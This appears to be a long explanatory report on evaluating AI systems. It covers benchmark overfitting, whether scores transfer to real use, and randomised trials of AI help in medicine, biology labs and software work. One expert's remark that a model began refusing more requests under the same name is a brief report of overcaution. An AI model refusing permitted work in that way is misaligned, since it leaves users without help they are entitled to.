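Sometimes a developer gets a higher score by luck alone. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a system, each of which would score 80% on an unlimited supply of questions, and tests them all on the same 500. Chance moves each score by about 1.8 points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best will score about 83%. The developer will then report a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. Similar versions tend to make similar errors, which weakens the effect, but a popular leaderboard may receive entries from hundreds of teams, which strengthens it.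 Dhar and colleagues mention a partial remedy called the Ladder, an algorithm that publishes a new best score only if it beats the previous one by a clear margin.

Developers can also make real changes that raise the score but don't help users, such as adding bullet points to get higher ratings from a model judge. The text-only X-ray model is an extreme example, because training improved its score without giving it any ability to read X-rays.

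Practising for a good test also builds the underlying skill, as it does for medical students, so Goodhart's law doesn't imply that every gain in score is meaningless. A gain is most likely to mislead when raising the score is much easier than improving the skill.

### Whether scores carry over to ordinary use

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding models cope with the way people really write. Of 718 requests that programmers had typed to coding assistants, 88% did little more than state the problem. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, which come from detailed reports. Kim and colleagues then used a language model to cut 381 of the benchmark tasks down to requests like the ones programmers had typed, keeping the code and the correct solution the same.

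All seven models solved fewer tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. The best, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. A casual tone made no consistent difference, but missing information did. For bug fixes, saying what the software *should* do raised the success rate by about 8 points in tests of four of the models, but real users rarely said this. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference.

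The best and worst models kept their places, but the order in the middle changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus by half a point. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but their solve rates imply a shift of only 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence that realistic requests change the ranking. They also tested no frontier models. The models they did test could not ask what the user wanted, as a good assistant would, so the loss in real use might be smaller.

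Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send it questions directly. Most people use a chatbot app or website, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software between the user and the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the API and chatbot versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to both versions of each system, five times each. Every question went into a new chat with memory turned off.

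The API versions scored 3.4 points higher on average. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were tested through the API. The systems' ranking often changed too. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the systems scored about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. A large lead on a benchmark therefore seems much more likely than a small one to hold when the setting changes.

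It isn't clear what causes the gap. Wang and colleagues gave the API versions publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. The companies do not confirm that a chatbot runs exactly the same model as the API, so different models may explain some of the gap. The researchers turned off tools such as web search where they could, so ordinary users who have these tools might get better answers. The hospital should therefore test the version its patients will use.

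Neither study included people describing their own problems. In the medical trial in *Nature Medicine*, models did well alone but much worse with human users, which suggests that this omission can matter a great deal.

### The 28 deployment cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue more broadly in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that benchmark scores mislead. They collected 28 cases (24 or 25 by other counts in the paper) from education, software, healthcare and law in which systems did well on a standard measure but fell short on something more important. They attribute these cases to three failures.

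*Proxy displacement* means using a convenient measure in place of the real goal. One American algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, which its designers treated as a measure of need. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same predicted costs. Without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those enrolled automatically, instead of 17.7%.

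*Temporal collapse* is mistaking performance at one moment for a lasting benefit. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but reviews found only weak and inconsistent evidence of a benefit later. *Distributional concealment* occurs when an average hides what happens to particular groups. Students who started behind often gained much less from personalised learning software than stronger students, so the average could rise while the gap between them widened.

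These cases are useful warnings, but they can't show how often benchmarks mislead, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them for having gone wrong. The collection includes no systems that scored well and then worked well. A fairer test would select systems by their benchmark scores before anyone knew how they performed in use, and then count the failures.

Many of the cases are also poor evidence about text generation. Only two of the nine healthcare cases clearly involve large language models. Others are about a sepsis predictor, X-ray classifiers and heart-monitor alarms, and two of the four legal cases are about scores for criminal defendants and prospective tenants. Some entries describe a concern instead of a measured failure. The entry on AI-written summaries, for example, relies on psychology experiments from 2006 and 2011, which found that people remember more when they have to recall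 material themselves.

In the strongest examples from text generation, researchers measured the failures directly. In one study, about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote had a known type of security weakness, and in another, a legal research tool gave false or unsupported information on 33% of queries. But researchers got both figures by running the tools on prepared prompts, as a benchmark does, so these examples also support building better benchmarks.

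Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure *utility*, the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

*C* is a list of measurements for a particular person, goal, setting and time. The "before" figure can be the person's ability before they ever used the system or their ability without its help at the same time. For example, 50% of patients might choose the right level of care before the hospital introduces its system, 70% with its help, and only 45% without it a year later. If nothing else has changed, the system adds 20 points while patients are using it but lowers their unaided performance by 5 points, and a benchmark score would show neither effect.

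Mondal and Bhardwaj's framework, SCU-GenEval, has four stages. Evaluators list the people affected and their goals, choose a valid measure for each goal, predict how the system might change people's abilities, and then measure the results over time and for each group. Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate it with invented numbers for an imaginary coding assistant. The assistant scores 89% on a coding benchmark, but its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. The paper does not include a trial of the framework.

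To reduce the cost, Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to predict long-term effects within days. They acknowledge that a simulator built from a language model may share the blind spots of the system it tests, and they would first calibrate it against data from real deployments. This seems right, but somebody would still have to run the expensive studies first.

### What benchmarks are good for

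Benchmarks are popular for good reasons. They give developers quick feedback, and other researchers can repeat the tests. Every system also answers the same questions, so a low score can't be due to harder ones. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) criticize benchmarks in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* but agree that benchmarks encouraged researchers to pursue shared directions.

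Speech recognition and machine translation, Reiter's examples of fields that test sets drove forward, also suggest that benchmarks work best when the test is close to the task. Someone who dictates a letter wants an accurate transcript, and a speech recognition benchmark counts transcription errors, so a better score usually means a better product. Translation is harder to score, but even BLEU was good enough to help developers discard bad ideas.

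Benchmarks can be expensive to run. In 2022, testing 30 models once on HELM, a large collection of tests, required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Weidinger and colleagues contrast this with older language benchmarks, which could be run on a laptop in a few hours.

Designers can also fix many of the faults. Private questions make memorisation much harder, and regularly replacing the questions limits both contamination and overfitting. However, this year's scores are then not comparable with last year's unless someone retests the old models. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but they had only four private benchmarks, and the main purpose of privacy is to prevent contamination. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using evidence from deployment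 to improve benchmarks. For example, if users keep misunderstanding code that works, designers could add a test of readability.

Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that better questions can't fix every problem. A test that measures cost will not measure need if it is made harder, and a test without users cannot show whether people lose skills over a year. This is a good objection to relying on benchmarks alone. But they also call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of utility, and "necessary" is too strong, because a useful system could do badly on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

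A sound benchmark is most useful for ruling systems out. If a system gets 30% of basic questions about drug doses wrong, the hospital can reject it without putting patients at risk. Benchmarks can also show when an update has made a system worse at a particular skill, or when there are large differences between systems on a well-defined task. A score of 92% on new, private exam questions would be a good reason for the hospital to go ahead with a trial.

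## Randomised trials with people who use the system

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use a system and compare them with the other participants. The result depends on both the text and what people do with it, so a trial can reveal failures that a benchmark misses, such as patients misreading or ignoring good advice.

### The steps of a trial

Suppose the hospital hopes its advice system will help people with minor illnesses recover at home instead of making an unnecessary visit. Researchers first turn this hope into a question that one experiment can answer. If people with a new minor illness can use the system, will more of them recover safely at home within two weeks?

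Next they choose a primary outcome, the one measurement they will use to judge the system, and publish it before they collect any data. Here, doctors could review each patient's records after 14 days and count a success if the patient stayed at home and recovered. If researchers skip this step, they can measure twenty things and report whichever looks best. Even when a system has no effect, a test of twenty unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

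The researchers also have to choose a comparison group. If its patients get no help, the measured benefit will include gains that a search engine would also have provided. The hospital wants to know whether the system improves on what patients do now, so the comparison group should be free to search the web or ring a relative.

A computer then assigns each patient to a group at random, which on average balances the groups even for characteristics that nobody measured. To keep this balance, researchers normally count all patients in their assigned group, even those who never opened the system. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

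Finally, the researchers estimate the effect and its uncertainty. If 180 of 1,800 patients succeed without the system (10%) and 234 of 1,800 succeed with it (13%), the estimated effect is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 5.1. The interval excludes zero, so the system probably helps, though perhaps only a little. With 200 patients in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from −3.2 to 9.2 points. That result would not be statistically significant, but it wouldn't show that the system doesn't work, because the system might still have nearly doubled the success rate.

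### How many people a trial needs

To choose the number of participants, researchers decide how small a difference they want to be able to detect. They also choose the trial's power, which is the probability of getting a significant result if the true difference is that large. Most aim for 80%. For two equal groups with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

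$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 13%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects take many more people to detect. A rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 people per group, while a rise from 10% to 11.5% takes about 6,700.

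If the system advises doctors, researchers may have to randomise doctors instead of patients, because a doctor can't forget the system's advice when seeing the next patient. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 90 patients per doctor, a correlation of just 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1.5, which raises a sample size of 1,770 to roughly 2,650.

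### Tailored letters for smokers

The University of Aberdeen's *STOP* project (Smoking Termination with computerised Personalisation) built a program that wrote letters encouraging people to stop smoking. Lennox, Osman, Reiter and colleagues tested it on 2,553 smokers from six general practices (*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, 2001).

Every participant filled in a questionnaire about their smoking. For the first group, the program used the answers to choose what to write. Smokers who disliked smoking but doubted they could stop received reasons to be confident, while those about to quit received practical advice. Everyone in the second group received the same letter, which the program had produced from a blank questionnaire. The third group received only a note thanking them for taking part.

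The primary outcome was whether people had gone without cigarettes for a week when the researchers contacted them six months later. Of the 154 people who said they had, the researchers could confirm only 89 with saliva tests. Another 33 had started smoking again before a nurse could take a sample. The researchers counted anyone they couldn't reach, or whose claim they couldn't confirm, as a smoker.

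The confirmed quit rates were 3.5% with the tailored letter, 4.4% with the fixed letter and 2.6% with no letter. The rate with the tailored letter was 0.9 percentage points lower than with the fixed one. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about −2.7 to 1.0 points, so tailoring could have helped at most about one extra smoker in a hundred to quit.

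It is less certain that the fixed letter worked. Lennox and colleagues planned to detect a rise from 8% to 13%, which required 590 people per group, but far fewer people quit than they expected. To detect a rise from 2.6% to 4.4%, they would have needed about 1,600 per group, nearly twice as many as they had. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that the fixed letter increased quitting by 66%, with an interval from −4% to 186%. They call the letter effective, which slightly overstates the evidence.

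The fixed letter was still the most valuable part of the design, because STOP's tailored letter did 35% better than no letter, and without the fixed letter the researchers might have attributed that gain to the tailoring. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice*, a plan for a later trial, cites a review of 25 trials with 28,189 people, in which tailored materials raised quit rates by 31%. The evidence was strongest where the comparison group received nothing, and STOP's result fits this pattern closely. The review also suggests that tailored materials do somewhat better than standard ones, so STOP does not settle the question for every kind of tailoring.

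Easier measurements would have led to the wrong conclusion, because people were more likely to remember the tailored letter than the fixed one (64% against 46%) and to have kept it (29% against 19%). About a fifth of the people who received no advice letter also said they remembered getting one.

### Members of the public with medical questions

The trial closest to the hospital's problem is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* and cited by Reiter. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly develops a severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

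Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. For most people in the last group, this was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service site. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

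When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In each group of people using the models, fewer than 34.5% of responses named one. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of no more than about 48%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them chose it in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the comparison group's rate.

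The 94.9% figure may overstate the models' accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a longer answer was more likely to match, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But this doesn't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Across the three models, 66% to 73% of conversations included a relevant condition, well below the rate the models achieved when given the full scenario. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

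The larger loss came afterwards, when people saw a correct suggestion but left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so people had little to guide them. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. The one who also said that the headache had come on suddenly received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

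Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Some exam scores were based on very few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain), which makes them noisy enough to hide a moderate relationship. Even so, these results give a hospital no reason to treat a passing exam score as evidence that patients will do well with the model's help.

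The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they gave a scenario and told to act like a patient without medical knowledge. It then talked to each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

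In scenarios where simulated patients did better, people were only slightly better at choosing a course of action and no better at naming conditions. The confidence intervals were wide, so there may be some relationship, but the result is a serious problem for Mondal and Bhardwaj's proposal to predict long-term effects with simulated users. If simulated users don't leave out symptoms the way people do, the simulation will miss one of the main ways that medical advice fails.

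The trial paid participants £2.25 each to work through written scenarios, and did not study patients in a real deployment. Patients frightened by their own symptoms might try harder, or they might panic and do worse. They would also know things about their own bodies that a written scenario leaves out.

The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. The closest thing to a replication with newer models is a trial in China, listed by Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. Its target was 6,360 people, who used either DeepSeek or a search engine on one of 48 written cases. Participants answered once without help and again after using their tool, to show how much each tool changed their answers. The trial ended in July 2025, but the registration, last updated that November, contains no results.

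Other tests of newer systems left out the users. In one, ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from 33 errors on 64 variants of just four cases, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which also argues that the format of the questions affects how often models fail. A newer model would probably beat GPT-4o on the scenarios, but this would not show that its users do better, since GPT-4o already did well at naming conditions on its own.

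### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills, partly because models outperform experts on some written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability carries over to practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to have access to the internet alone (76 people) or to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Staff who assessed the participants' samples did not know which group had produced them.

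The primary outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because attendance came after randomisation, so the people who stayed in the two groups may have differed. With several tasks to compare, one significant result could also be due to chance.

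The main result is also weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

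The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that models increase success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with models. Mid-2025 models most likely gave novices modest help, much less than the experts had predicted.

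The benchmarks did not measure several things that mattered in the laboratory. Novices could not always tell when an answer was wrong, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Models seem to help novices much more when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A trial of written answers could therefore greatly overstate how much the same models help novices with practical work.

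### Patients at clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes and omissions. The officer sees a green light if there is no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), and the later version runs automatically.

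Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% in a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then describes a randomised trial that tested whether patients were any healthier. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or the wrong prescription. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

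Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Failure was slightly more common with the tool before adjustment and less likely with it afterwards, but neither result is clear evidence of a difference.

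The uneven spread of patients between clinics probably explains this. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most officers happened to have the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is easy to misread. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although treatment failed for more patients in the AI group.

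Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only comments on a clinician's notes. The formula above gives about 2,300 patients per group for this. Their design effect of 1.5 and an allowance for losing 10% of patients raise the number to about 3,900 per group, and they aimed for 9,000 patients in total. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would be well worth four cents per patient, but detecting it would take over 32,000 patients in total, before allowing for losses.

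Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That number probably refers to a smaller effect or a rarer outcome, since the trial paper gives a figure of over 100,000 for rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

The tool had clearer benefits during the visit itself. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool, and the odds for the diagnosis were 74% higher. But clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The researchers found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics.

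Like the members of the public in the UK, the officers often did not act on good advice. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool showed a red light. They rated its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases.

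### A chatbot that interviews patients

Patients do not usually know which of their symptoms matter, so doctors ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a 1975 study in which doctors who had read the referral letter and questioned the patient had already reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. A medical chatbot could also question patients. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people without medical training said they valued a model that asked for more information first, even if they had to wait longer for an answer.

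Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) asks patients about their symptoms, chooses further questions based on the possible diagnoses, and lets patients correct its summary of their answers. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient talked to AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and the doctor received the conversation and a summary.

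A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Reviewers who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but considered the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

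These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care. The doctors had also read AMIE's conversations and suggested diagnoses before seeing the patients, which makes the comparison between the doctors and AMIE harder to interpret.

The patients were probably easier to help than the average person with a worrying symptom. They all had English as their main language and used a computer instead of a phone, and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. The physicians watching did not stop any chats, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). A hospital that left its patients alone with the system would lose that protection.

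### When AI help made a clear difference

In some trials, people have done much better with the AI system than without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of students with a model were right, compared with none of those without one.

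One likely reason for the contrast with the UK trial is that medical students know which details to give a model and can better judge its suggestions. The students also had more to gain, because hardly any of them would recognise a rare disease unaided, while the UK scenarios were about common conditions that people could look up.

Trained doctors also sometimes gain little from AI, so a lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, although the AI did better than either group.

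Conversational systems have also done well in mental health. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which people who used a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial is good evidence that offering the chatbot is better than making people wait, but some of the improvement may have come from receiving any kind of help or from expecting to improve. A third group given an ordinary self-help booklet, like the fixed letter in the Aberdeen trial, would have helped the researchers estimate how much the conversations themselves contributed.

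## Practical obstacles to trials of fast-changing models

To detect a rise in safe recoveries at home from 10% to 13%, the hospital needs about 3,540 patients. If 150 enrol each week and doctors check each patient's records two weeks later, the trial takes six months, not counting design and ethical approval. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, and many people in the comparison group may be asking another chatbot about their symptoms.

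### METR's trials with software developers

Two trials of AI tools for programmers show how quickly such problems can undermine a design that worked a few months earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports the results of both in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026).

In early 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancelled out and a small group could give a useful result. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

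The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. According to the study's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The study measured the slowdown in experienced developers working on code they knew well, with models that are now long out of date. The developers' mistake matters more than the slowdown, because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

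METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, access to AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was −4% (−15% to +9%). At face value, the tools had improved a lot since the spring, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

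A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the developer submits only the other eight, AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 76, and the trial would show a saving of 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer chooses the tasks before the researchers randomise them.

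Other problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Task time also became hard to measure when developers used several AI agents at once. If an agent works for three hours while the developer spends 20 minutes instructing and checking it and otherwise works on something else, the task could count as 20 minutes or three hours.

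It is hard to say how far off the estimates are. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains. Half is probably too many, since the 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks. But the missing tasks may have had larger gains than any in the data, so 20% isn't an upper limit.

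### What METR did next

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* argues that nobody is likely to repeat these measurements, because AI is now so common in software work. Surveys are one cheap alternative. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

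These numbers are not very reliable. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded. METR's staff, who knew about the early-2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. The researchers could look at public work for two of them, and were confident that both had exaggerated.

A more promising approach is to compare one model with another, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

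Because the task is fixed, participants can't withhold tasks from the trial. But the result covers only that task, which has an unusually clear measure of success. The pilot also can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. That comparison hardly matters for many decisions, such as whether a company that already has the old model should pay for a new one.

### Nine challenges and their remedies

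Researchers in other fields have faced similar problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run human uplift studies, which are trials that measure how access to an AI system changes what people can do. The studies covered biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other subjects, and had a median of 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges from the interviews and sorted them by the kind of validity they threaten.

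| Validity threatened | Challenge | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The tasks cover only some of the ways to reach a goal | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Construct | It is unclear what the comparison group should be allowed to use | Agreed control conditions |
| Construct and internal | The model changes during the trial | Frozen model versions |
| Internal | The comparison group uses AI, or learns from people who do | Monitoring, separate schedules, restricted laptops |
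| Internal and external | Participants differ in their skill with AI, and the skill grows | Training, or balancing the groups by experience |
| Internal and external | Participants know they have AI and expect it to help | Assessors who do not know the groups |
| External | The people of interest are rare, expensive or dangerous | Phased rollouts to real users |
| External | Commercial and security concerns keep details secret | Fuller reports for approved readers |
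| External | Results may not hold for later models or more practised users | Shared tasks and baselines across studies |

Changes to the model during a trial are the problem most specific to AI. One expert noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests under the same name. In a hospital trial, if the supplier updates the system for every patient on the same day, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of two versions. If some patients get the update earlier than others, patients in the same group no longer receive the same treatment. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, therefore tell researchers to fix the version for the whole study. This depends on the supplier's cooperation. It also protects internal validity but somewhat reduces external validity, because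 the hospital may end up with a precise result about a model it can no longer buy.

Agreed control conditions would make studies easier to compare, but no single condition suits every question. The hospital's comparison group can use whatever patients use now, so if a third of them ask a chatbot, the result should reflect that. To measure what AI does for people who would otherwise have none, a researcher has to keep the comparison group from using it, which is much harder than withholding a new drug.

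Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial with this difficulty. The company gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of access to its agent, Claude Code. Of these, 42% used AI to analyse data, but so did 35% of the comparison group. If AI halved analysis time for everyone who used it, the two groups' average times would differ by only about 4%. The actual difference may have been larger, since the comparison group may have used weaker tools, but a trial like this can easily miss a substantial benefit.

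Training participants to use AI removes one source of noise but can make them less representative of the people being studied. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little benefit but might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. Whether to train participants depends on whom they represent. Ordinary patients will not take a course before asking about a headache, so training participants would make the hospital's trial misleading. Training makes more sense in a study of misuse, because a determined attacker would take the time to learn.

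Phased rollouts avoid several of these problems. A company that can't give a new product to everyone on the same day could choose the order at random and compare the people who already have it with those still waiting. The participants are real users doing their own work, and researchers don't have to recruit anyone. The comparison ends when the last group gets access, so this method suits effects that appear quickly.

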